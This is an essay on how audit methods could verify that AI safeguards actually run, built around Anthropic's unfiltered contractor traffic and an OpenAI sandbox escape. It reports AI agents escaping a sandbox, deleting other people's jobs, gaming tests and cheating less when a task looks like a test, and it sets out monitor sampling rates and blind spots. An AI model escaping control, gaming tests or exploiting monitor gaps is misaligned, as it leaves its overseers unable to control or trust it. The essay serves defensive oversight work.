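OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox that the company had tested, and Anthropic ran cyber tests that it mistakenly believed had no internet connection. In both cases, the safeguard wasn't doing what the company thought it was. A red team can measure how hard a safeguard is to defeat, but the result applies only to the system the team attacked, as it was at the time. Someone also has to check that the safeguard runs everywhere it should, every day. Auditors in older industries have worked out how to do this.

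### Design and operation

American auditors follow *AS 2201*, a standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), when they examine a listed company's safeguards against errors and fraud in its accounts. They test whether a safeguard would achieve its aim if it ran as intended (design effectiveness) and whether it did run as intended, everywhere it should, over a stated period (operating effectiveness).

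Suppose a company requires a manager to approve any payment above $10,000. If a clerk can avoid the rule by splitting a $30,000 payment into four, the design is faulty. If the manager went on holiday and left a stack of signed blank forms, the design may be fine but the rule failed in operation. Red-teamers who try to get past an AI company's filter for dangerous biology questions are testing its design. They won't learn that the company has switched the filter off for other users.

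The PCAOB ranks methods of testing by how much evidence they usually produce. Asking staff produces the least, and is never enough alone to show that a safeguard works. Watching staff produces more, inspecting documents produces more still, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the check independently, produces the most. Auditors also do walkthroughs, following one transaction from its origin to the final accounts with the same documents and software the staff use, and questioning people along the way. They vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them. A safeguard can pass despite an occasional lapse, but concluding that it works generally takes more evidence than concluding that it doesn't.

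Computer security has similar methods. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, has assessors examine documents, interview people and test equipment. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5*, they break each safeguard into separate statements to check, and choose how deeply and how widely to apply each method. The announcement of a draft of NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) warns that such assessments "are not about checklists". NIST wants assessors to verify that a safeguard exists, meets its stated objective and produces the security the organisation wanted.

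Customers of cloud companies often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the company's safeguards. A Type 1 report covers the design of those safeguards on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months. An AI developer's announcement that a new model's safeguards withstood red-teaming resembles a Type 1 report, because it doesn't show how the safeguards operate over time.

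### Making a loosely described threat auditable

An auditor can check whether a safeguard is operating without knowing much about the attacker. To test the claim "Our safeguards stop people from getting help with biological weapons," a red team needs to know who these people are and how much time and money they have. An auditor needs a control objective (a specific target for the safeguard), a population (everything the target applies to), a sample of that population, and a definition of failure. The table gives an invented example.

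| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Control objective | The biology filter screens every exchange before the user sees an answer, unless the user is on a list of approved researchers |
| Population | Every exchange from January to June, whether it came through the app, the programming interface, a reseller, a contractor or an employee |
| Sample | 300 past exchanges chosen at random, plus 30 new test messages on each route |
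| Failure | A past exchange with no filter decision on record, or a test message that gets an answer |

Each test message contains a harmless phrase that the company has programmed the filter to block. Two auditors could disagree about which terrorists are most dangerous and still agree on whether a message got an answer. The test messages show only whether the filter works now, so the auditor needs records to find out whether it worked in March.

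The threat also matters when the company decides whom to exempt. If the list of approved researchers includes everyone with an "internal" account, the filter could meet its objective while leaving thousands of people unscreened. The auditor should therefore check who is on the list and why.

The auditor should draw the sample from records that don't depend on the safeguard, such as bills or a count of all the answers the model produced. If the 300 past exchanges come from the filter's own log, every one of them will have a filter decision, because the filter writes the log. The auditor will then find no failures, even if half of the company's traffic never reached the filter.

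Anthropic had this problem when it looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it used an AI agent to find test runs that might have had internet access. The agent missed a set of them, and Anthropic noticed only while collecting transcripts to share with METR. One of the missed runs contained the fourth incident, so reading the original 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed it.

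### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor checks 300 random exchanges and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an auditor checks 300 exchanges and finds no filter failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the filter fails on less than about 1% of exchanges. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean checks, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks. If the auditor finds one failure in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

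This calculation describes ordinary traffic, but attackers don't choose their routes at random. Suppose the filter works perfectly on every route except one, which carries 0.1% of the traffic and has no filter. A random sample of 300 exchanges has a 74% chance of missing that route entirely. The auditor's conclusion that the filter fails less than 1% of the time would be correct, but an attacker who found the route would succeed every time.

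It is better to test each route separately. If the filter is off on a route, a single test message will reveal it. If the filter fails on one message in ten, 29 messages give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A company with 20 routes would need 580 messages, which a computer could send every night.

### Why coverage matters more than strength

Coverage is the share of relevant activity on which a safeguard runs. If a filter stops 99% of the bad requests it sees but sees only 90% of them, the share that gets through is:

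1 − 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.109, or 10.9%

| Bad requests the filter sees | Share of those it stops | Bad requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 10.1% |
| 99% | 99% | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1.1% |

Cutting the filter's errors by a factor of ten barely changes the number of bad requests that get through, because most of them never reach the filter. Extending the filter to nine-tenths of the requests that don't reach it reduces that number by more than 80%.

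Coverage in this formula means the share of bad requests that the filter checks, which may be very different from the share of all traffic it checks. If half of the attackers switch to an unfiltered route, about 55% of bad requests get through. An auditor therefore learns little about a company's protection from the claim "our filter runs on 99.9% of traffic" unless the company also says who can use the remaining 0.1%.

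### Eleven months without a filter

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed a coverage gap of this kind. In May 2025, it first released models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with the models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access during those months, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

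The cause was a flag, a setting attached to the traffic, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. As with the shared fault in the replication example, one mistake disabled both the safeguard, here the classifiers' blocking, and the logging that would have shown it was off. The exchanges never reached reviewers, so someone would have had to go back to the raw transcripts to discover the problem afterwards.

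Anthropic had left contractor vetting to outside vendors, many of which couldn't have screened out a would-be attacker. It acknowledges that a vendor could probably have hired someone planning an attack, for instance as a red-teamer.

Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model read everything the users had written in the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same platforms, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had harmless or harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

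This is fairly reassuring, but the search was thin where an attacker would most likely have hidden. Red-teamers were supposed to ask for dangerous information, so a malicious one would not have stood out. At the 95% level, thirty clean transcripts are consistent with as many as 34 bad ones among the 378, and staff could have read all 378. An auditor would also want to know how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 overlooked. Anthropic could estimate this by planting 300 harmful conversations among the transcripts and counting how many the model misses.

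Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, argues that short conversations may not be safe, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, in which case a single answer could help substantially.

The gap also undermined Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February while the classifiers were still off. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has now changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also thinks finding the gap makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us".

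To an accountant, the gap would be just as serious even though nobody found misuse. Under the PCAOB's standard, the severity of a flaw depends on whether the safeguard could reasonably have missed an error and how large that error might have been, not on whether an error occurred. If a company has to correct a material error in accounts it has already published, the auditor should take this as a sign of a "material weakness", and even one such weakness requires an adverse opinion. Anthropic's revised risk rating looks a lot like such a correction, though a risk rating is not a set of accounts.

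Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this. It did so partly to get other developers to look for the same gap. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, which may mean that their classifiers ran without interruption or that nobody checked.

### Which test would have found the gap

The table applies several audit tests to the months when the classifiers were off.

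| Test | What the auditor does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the safeguards team whether the classifiers screen everyone outside the company | The team sincerely says yes |
| Inspection of the classifiers' log | Checks 300 logged exchanges | No failures, because the log leaves out the contractors |
| Walkthrough | Follows one contractor's message from the keyboard to the answer | The auditor finds the flag |
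| Re-performance | Sends a test message from a contractor's account | The model answers, which reveals the gap |
| Reconciliation | Compares the number of answers the model gave with the number of decisions the classifiers made | A shortfall that includes about 133 million exchanges |

The walkthrough and the test message would each have taken an afternoon, but only an auditor who thought of the contractors would have tried them. An auditor working from the routes in Anthropic's February report would have tried neither, because that report omitted the feedback platforms.

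Reconciliation is the best of these tests for finding gaps that nobody suspects, because it doesn't depend on anyone's list of routes. It would still have needed some follow-up, since Anthropic had created the flag for internal use, so some shortfall was normal and staff might have explained it away. The auditor would have had to sort the unscreened traffic by account holder, which would have shown tens of thousands of outsiders under an internal label.

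An audit's result also depends on the period it covers. The PCAOB's auditors give an opinion as of a particular date, and they don't need to test the old version of a safeguard if the company has repaired it and run the new version for long enough to test. An auditor reporting on Anthropic's classifiers as of 15 July 2026 might have passed them, since by then they had been running on the platforms for about three months. An audit like SOC 2's Type 2, covering the previous twelve months, should have recorded the failure.

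### Other gaps at the same company

Anthropic's August report describes several other safeguards that were not running where the company thought they were. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic about a problem at its data-labelling vendors. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers blocking anything. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then the access had been open for several weeks.

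In another case that Mowshowitz describes, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't monitoring told an agent to start other agents on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions let the new agents run unmonitored and without asking for permission. Anthropic noticed because an agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. Separately, a filter meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of the training data had failed for several generations of models. Anthropic discovered this while investigating a recent model's behaviour.

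In each of these cases, Anthropic learned about the gap from an outsider, from damage, or while looking into something else. A less conspicuous agent might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Routine coverage tests would have given the company a way to find such gaps without depending on luck.

Some gaps in monitoring are deliberate, because reading everything is expensive. One of Anthropic's monitors reads all the outputs that include extended reasoning from its most common agent set-ups. It reads 5% of other outputs that include both extended reasoning and tool use. Anthropic samples 0.2% of its remaining internal traffic that involves tools. If an agent took ten harmful steps and the monitor sampled each one independently, it would miss all ten 60% of the time at the 5% rate and 98% at the 0.2% rate.

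A sampled step may still never reach a person. Anthropic uses a further stage of software to discard likely false alarms, and staff then read about 50 cases a week. In Anthropic's tests, this stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two tests it also discarded most of the real problems. Because testing the monitor alone would make the system look much better than it is, an auditor should plant harmful actions at the start of the process and count how many reach a human reader.

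### Following the rules and being safe

An auditor who checks whether a company followed its procedures doesn't have to judge whether its models are safe. Anthropic's February report could have passed the yearly outside check on the company's procedures even though the report's rating for biological weapons was based on an incomplete list of risks.

Judging whether the risk is low requires examining the argument and the evidence, which takes more access and expertise. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of this kind only if a risk report covers a model over the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that readers need to assess the overall risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but it did not request one of the August report.

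The policy is stricter about who can do a required review. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and their success can't depend entirely on working for companies like it. Neither they nor their managers can be relatives, partners or housemates of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic gives them the report, removing only what it must for legal reasons, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They say where they disagree and whether the public version leaves out anything important. Anthropic can stop them from revealing confidential information but not from criticising the company.

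A review becomes compulsory when a model crosses Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, but Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. So the rule might leave a review optional in the cases where a second opinion would matter most.

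### What METR's reviews could establish

Anthropic has given METR more access than its policy requires, though the amount has varied. In May 2026, METR reviewed the February report's argument that the risk from automated research was very low, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says its evidence included a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report.

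In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They worked from a narrower basis, the internal version of the August report alone, and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

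Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. They also thought, because of examples Anthropic had withheld from the public, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

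A reader who saw only that METR agreed with the "low" rating would miss most of this. If the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough, the conclusion may not apply to the next model. The review also shows why outsiders need the unredacted version, since readers of the public one would have had a higher opinion of the monitoring than METR did.

None of this amounts to an audit in the PCAOB's sense. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor must decline to give an opinion or withdraw if the company restricts what the auditor can examine. Reviewers who read only the company's own report can find weak arguments in it, but they can't discover that a classifier is off if the company doesn't know. The scope of a review also matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's classifiers were off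 for contractors throughout that exercise, but the exercise concerned misaligned agents and gave no assurance about biological weapons.

A scale of assurance levels would make these differences easier to see. Accountants already distinguish a full audit, which gives "reasonable assurance", from a review, which gives only "limited assurance". A comparable scale for AI might put a reading of the company's documents at the bottom. Independent tests of selected safeguards over a stated period would come next. The top level would require continuous access and methods that work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. METR's October review would be at the bottom, although METR was open about the review's limits. Its November review drew on extensive non-public data and would rank higher, but METR was assessing the pace of research rather than whether safeguards were running.

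### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the developer was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not its competitors joined.

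In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR couldn't do this job because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

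The point about authority is the most serious. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor after an awkward finding, because the supervisor's powers come from the law, whereas Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR. A contract could at least discourage this by requiring advance notice and letting METR publish the reasons, much as METR can already disclose whether Anthropic has redacted its work. The objection about social ties matters more when METR reports that an argument is convincing than when it reports that a test message from a contractor's account got through, because anyone else with access can repeat the test.

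Anthropic has also tried a much less independent reviewer, its own Mythos 5 model. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the August report's section on misalignment was misleading. The model took 24 minutes, noted its own conflict of interest and judged the section largely faithful. It also criticised the section for being "more reassuring than the full record supports" in one place, and for completely redacting an important incident that Anthropic could have described in general terms. Under the PCAOB's rules, auditors can't rely on people who lack objectivity, however competent they are, and a Claude model assessing the risk from Claude models would surely fail that test. Its favourable judgement is therefore weak evidence, but people can check its criticisms, which Anthropic agreed were fair.

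There may not yet be much to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She worries that talk of "auditing" is scientifically premature, and wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop standards.

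Cotra is right about the overall risk of losing control of AI, where an auditor would mostly be certifying one expert's judgement. But anyone with the right records can check a claim like "the classifiers screened every contractor's message in March", and that kind of claim was false for eleven months. Developers could start publishing coverage figures for each route, and have outsiders test them, without waiting for agreement on how to measure misalignment.

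## What can be built and tested when the threat cannot be specified?

An auditor can confirm that a biology filter screens every message, but the filter screens only for requests its designers anticipated. In his commentary on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Mowshowitz calls it a doomed approach to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail". The framework covers only dangers that OpenAI can name and measure. Its first version had a category for "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody had identified yet. OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025 and, by Mowshowitz's reading, now plans to revise the framework whenever a new danger becomes known.

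Waiting for a danger to become known is fine if the first case does little damage, but it is a bad plan for harms that can't be undone and for models that are better than their designers at finding routes to harm that nobody listed. Testers still need a stated threat to test against, so developers can't give up on lists of threats. They also need some way to judge how much a list leaves out, and some safeguards that don't depend on it.

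### Eight pathways and everything else

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report names eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, according to Mowshowitz, and it takes a position on how much that list leaves out. The model could hold back effort across safety research or sabotage particular parts of it. It could hide flaws in code or poison training data to help future misaligned models. It could copy itself out of the company or keep running secretly inside it. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

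Anthropic divides the total risk from misaligned models into three parts:

total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from misalignment that someone engineered

Most of the argument concerns the first part. The report addresses the second briefly, by claiming that its threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic says it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and found these pathways. For each one, it argues either that the pathway is unlikely or that the company would notice and limit the damage. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tends to reason that if the clearest form of a danger is unlikely, the other forms probably are too.

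This argument has some merit. A model attempting a ninth pathway would probably still have to hide its reasoning, misuse its access or get past a monitor, and safeguards built for the first eight might catch that.

Mowshowitz replies that the eight pathways would be good evidence only if they were a "held out test set". Machine learning researchers test a model on examples they kept out of its training, because a model can do well on familiar examples without having learned anything general. Anthropic chose its safeguards with the eight pathways in mind, so success against those eight is expected and is little evidence that the safeguards would work against a ninth.

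The same report contains some evidence for his side. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz points out that the report's analysis doesn't directly deal with cyber attacks, so something outside the analysis changed its conclusion. The incidents weren't catastrophes and don't refute a claim about catastrophic harm, but the list hadn't prepared anyone to look for them.

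The pathways also assume a model that does harm on purpose, so they are a poor guide to accidental harm. Mowshowitz notes that much of the damage at OpenAI this summer was incidental, including some corruption of the company's training process by agents trying to do well on a test.

### Safeguards that name no attacker

The draft SL5 standard proposes a physical limit on outgoing data. This limit works equally well against a spy, a bribed employee and a model, so engineers can test it without deciding which of these to worry about. Several other safeguards share this property, at least partly. The targets in the table are invented.

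| Safeguard | Measurable target | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logging | Of 1,000 test actions spread over every route, all appear within a minute in a record that models can't alter | That anyone would recognise a harmful action in the record |
| Limits on permissions | In 500 randomly chosen sessions, no agent can open a system that its task doesn't require | That an agent can't do harm with the access its task does require |
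| Time to detect | Staff receive an alert within 30 minutes of 95% of planted actions | That real harmful actions would resemble the planted ones |
| Time to shut down | In unannounced monthly drills, every copy of a model stops within five minutes of the order | That somebody would give the order, or that no copy is running elsewhere |
| Staged release | Each stage starts only after a set number of sessions without a serious incident | That later users, and the model itself, will behave as they did earlier |

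Logging is possibly the most useful of these against surprises, because a complete record lets investigators search the past for a danger nobody knew about at the time. Anthropic did this when it searched hundreds of millions of old transcripts. Its policy calls for an "eyes on everything" state by the time its models reach its threshold for automated research. In that state, the company would keep records of all critical development work and have AI systems search them for problems.

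Searching the records again requires a list of what to look for. Anthropic's monitors look for sabotage, deception of users, weakened security, attempts to avoid observation and steps along the eight pathways. Mowshowitz would add anything the monitor can't make sense of. A developer could test that by planting strange but harmless behaviour and counting how often the monitor flags it.

He also objects to exempting any activity completely from monitoring. Anthropic doesn't monitor steps in which a model uses no tools, on the theory that they can't be dangerous. If it checked a random 1% of them, it would have a 95% chance of seeing any behaviour that occurred in 300 steps at least once, whether or not anyone had anticipated it.

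Two of these safeguards together can support a stronger promise than either could alone:

most data that can leave = speed limit × time until shutdown

Suppose a company needs an hour to notice and stop a theft of two terabytes of weights. A thief could copy them all over a ten-gigabit connection in 27 minutes. If the company limits the connection to one gigabyte a day, the thief can take only about 42 megabytes in an hour, or 0.002% of the weights. The same limit applies to thieves nobody has anticipated, provided that the data leaves through that connection. It would not protect a password, which is a few bytes long.

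In a staged release, a clean record at one stage supports only a small expansion at the next. Suppose employees use a new model for 3,000 sessions without a serious incident. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a next stage of 30,000 sessions would produce about 30 serious incidents. To keep the expected number at one or below, each stage could be only a third as large as all the earlier stages combined, even if none of them had a serious incident. Getting from 3,000 sessions to a million would then take about 20 stages. I know of no developer that expands this slowly.

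Staged release therefore suits harms that a company can notice and repair. It is a weak defence where even one incident would be unacceptable, or where a model might behave well until more people depended on it. It is still better than releasing everything at once. Anthropic staged its internal use of Model 2, which it doesn't plan to release, by using it first in places with stronger controls.

### OpenAI's monitoring after the escape

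Before July 2026, OpenAI decided what to monitor by predicting which work was most dangerous. It mainly monitored models its staff were using and its most advanced reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped its test and reached Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated it.

In August, OpenAI described a replacement. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small unit of text. They pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive AI investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The system still relies on categories, but they describe conduct, so it doesn't need to know why an agent is breaking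 into a server. It should flag the agent whether it is trying to cheat on a test or trying to escape.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects concerning activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have another 30 minutes to prove it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. In November, OpenAI described a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

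The rule to pause by default may matter more than any of these times. Staff who saw the early warnings before the break-in let the tests continue. Under the new rule, staff who are unsure should pause the tests.

The 30 minutes start only when the system detects something, so a monitor that took three days to detect a theft could still meet the target. OpenAI could account for this delay by planting harmful actions at random times and publishing the time from each action to the pause, along with the share of actions that nobody flagged.

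OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. A company that spends $50 million running these models would spend about $10 million more to monitor them. That is expensive, but a serious breach would cost most companies much more.

Deciding which models to include is harder. The new monitoring is compulsory for training and evaluations that use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all tool use. OpenAI therefore still has to judge a model's ability before deciding whether to monitor it, and that judgement failed in July. Monitoring every model that has tools would remove the need for that judgement. Weaker models generally cost less to run, so the extra 20% should cost less too.

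OpenAI also rebuilt its networks so that losing control of one workload or service shouldn't, by itself, give an agent access to the internet. This requirement can be stated without specifying an attacker, because it assumes control has been lost, whatever the cause. Testers can give a red team control of each component in turn and check whether the team can reach the internet, which takes 50 tests for 50 components. But agents that can find one new flaw may find two, and testing every pair of those components would take 1,225 tests.

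### Safety cases for training runs

In late September, OpenAI went beyond describing its controls. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that staff should have to set out their safety argument in structured documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run goes ahead. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

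*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses safety cases for deploying a system in a given context. A safety case for training is harder to make because the model is still changing, so the system at the end of the run is not the one the argument was about.

The Chinese journalist 卜 describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documentation has to cover how the developer trains the model to behave, isolates it and monitors it. A colleague then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to reply. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader each have a veto. The company should have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a discovery, such as a new security flaw, undermines the argument.

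The dissenting report is the part aimed most directly at incomplete lists, since it assigns someone to find what the others missed. OpenAI could check whether this works by removing a known danger from a draft and seeing whether the dissenter puts it back. The three executives' vetoes help less than their number suggests, because executives who read the same document can all overlook the same omission.

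OpenAI's guidelines call for monitors with high recall, which means catching a large share of cases, but only for known types of misbehaviour. A developer can measure this, but even a 99% score wouldn't show how well the monitor catches unknown types. Two other rules don't depend on knowing the type. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and the company keeps records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. A developer can easily test the first rule by sending a fake alert at 3 a.m., but this only tests whether someone acknowledges the alert, which takes one click, and not whether they investigate it, which may take days. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

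### What carmakers do about hazards nobody listed

Carmakers faced a similar problem with automated driving. A car can cause a crash even when no part has failed, because its sensors and software mishandle a situation the designers didn't foresee, such as a pale lorry against a bright sky. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with these cases. It sorts driving situations by whether anyone has identified them and whether they are hazardous.

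Engineers deal with known hazardous situations by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive itself. They look for unknown ones through simulation, track tests and driving on public roads, and deal with those they find in the same way. Nobody claims to have found them all, so the manufacturer has to set a criterion for acceptable remaining risk in advance, then collect enough evidence to argue that the car meets it.

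Collecting the evidence can take years. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. But the result would cover every hazard on those roads, including ones nobody had listed, because the test samples actual driving rather than a list of known hazards.

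AI developers can use the same approach for accidents. If a company counts serious incidents across millions of ordinary coding sessions, it learns something about all the ways those sessions go wrong. The approach works much less well for attacks because attackers, unlike the icy bends a car encounters, seek out a system's weakest points. The count also has to restart, at least in part, with each new model, and developers now release models every few weeks.

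### Estimating what a search has missed

A red team's results contain some information about what the team hasn't found. Suppose the team reports 200 successful attacks and sorts them into types. If most types have turned up many times, the search has probably found most of the types it can find. If new types keep appearing once each, there are probably many more types left to find.

The Good-Turing estimate puts a number on this. Alan Turing developed the idea during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953:

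chance that the next finding is a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / total findings

If 30 of the 200 findings are of a type seen only once, the estimated chance that the next finding will be of a new type is 30/200, or 15%. This is because any of the 200 findings could have come last, and the last one would have been a new type only if no other finding shared its type. That is true of 30 of the 200.

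The estimate is uncertain. If another 15 types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 22%. The estimate also depends on how the team defines a type. A team that counts every attack involving a fictional story as one type will have fewer types that appear once than a team that splits stories into ten kinds, so its search will look closer to finished. The developer should therefore set the categories before the search begins.

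The most important condition on the 15% estimate is that the next finding comes from the same people, using the same tools against the same safeguards. An automated attacker may find types that the human team would never have reached, and the estimate doesn't account for these. It also doesn't measure severity, so the next new type could be anything from a nuisance to a disaster.

Even so, it gives the developer a prediction to check. Suppose the team was finding 20 successful attacks a week and the developer then repairs every known type. If the repairs work and the team searches as before, it should now find about three a week, all of them new. If the team finds ten, the repairs have failed or created new weaknesses, or the search has changed.

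Software engineers use a related method, borrowed from ecologists who count fish, to estimate how many faults two reviewers have both missed. It would also suit a list of pathways. Suppose an outside group that hasn't seen Anthropic's eight pathways writes ten of its own, and four match. The estimated total is 8 × 10 / 4 = 20. The two groups have found 14 between them, which leaves about six that neither thought of. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and it is probably too low because people who have read the same papers tend to think of the same dangers. But a poor match would be strong evidence that the list was incomplete, and the exercise would take a few days.

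### Scenarios the designers never see

Mowshowitz's complaint about the eight pathways suggests reserving some threats for testing. One team writes 100 threat scenarios, shows 50 to the people building the safeguards, and withholds the other 50 until the design is final. Suppose the safeguards then stop 47 of the scenarios the builders saw and 33 of those they didn't. Against threats it hasn't considered, the developer should expect a success rate closer to 66% than 94%, and with only 50 withheld scenarios, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 78%.

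Even 66% may overstate how well the safeguards work if the team split the scenarios at random, since each reserved scenario probably resembles some that the designers saw. Reserving whole categories is a harder test. A developer with eight pathways could show its designers six and test the resulting safeguards on the other two.

A reserved scenario can be used only once, because after the designers learn why their safeguard failed, they will fix that failure and the scenario will be familiar. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new scenarios, preferably from outsiders. Real incidents are a useful source because nobody at the company invented them. For example, a developer could check whether the safeguards it had in June would have caught what happened at OpenAI in July.

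Anthropic has similarly committed to validating the methods it uses in alignment assessments, which examine how its models tend to behave, through exercises on intentionally misaligned models. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier exercise of this kind, in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither, did not. The result is encouraging for cases where investigators have full access and know that there is something to find, but real investigators don't know whether there is.

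The scenarios have to stay secret from the model too. Anthropic trained an experimental version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, then gave it a coding task that it could pass only by cheating. When the instructions presented the task as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less. A model could also cheat less on a scenario that had leaked into its training data, and the developer would see an improvement that wouldn't carry over to real work.

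No procedure of this kind gets entirely beyond human imagination, because somebody had to think of the reserved scenarios. They can show how well a safeguard copes with threats its designers missed, but not with threats that everybody missed.

### Holding back the model

If no adequate test exists, a developer can choose not to go ahead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, has made the fullest case for this.

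Two of its researchers, Barnett and Thiergart, argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that every safety evaluation rests on assumptions, which developers should have to state and defend. Examples include the assumptions that the threat modelling is comprehensive and that the test tasks are good substitutes for the real danger. They think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, and that regulators should require developers to halt development when they can't. By that standard, Anthropic's argument for its eight pathways would probably fail, because a careful search that finds eight dangers doesn't establish that there are only eight.

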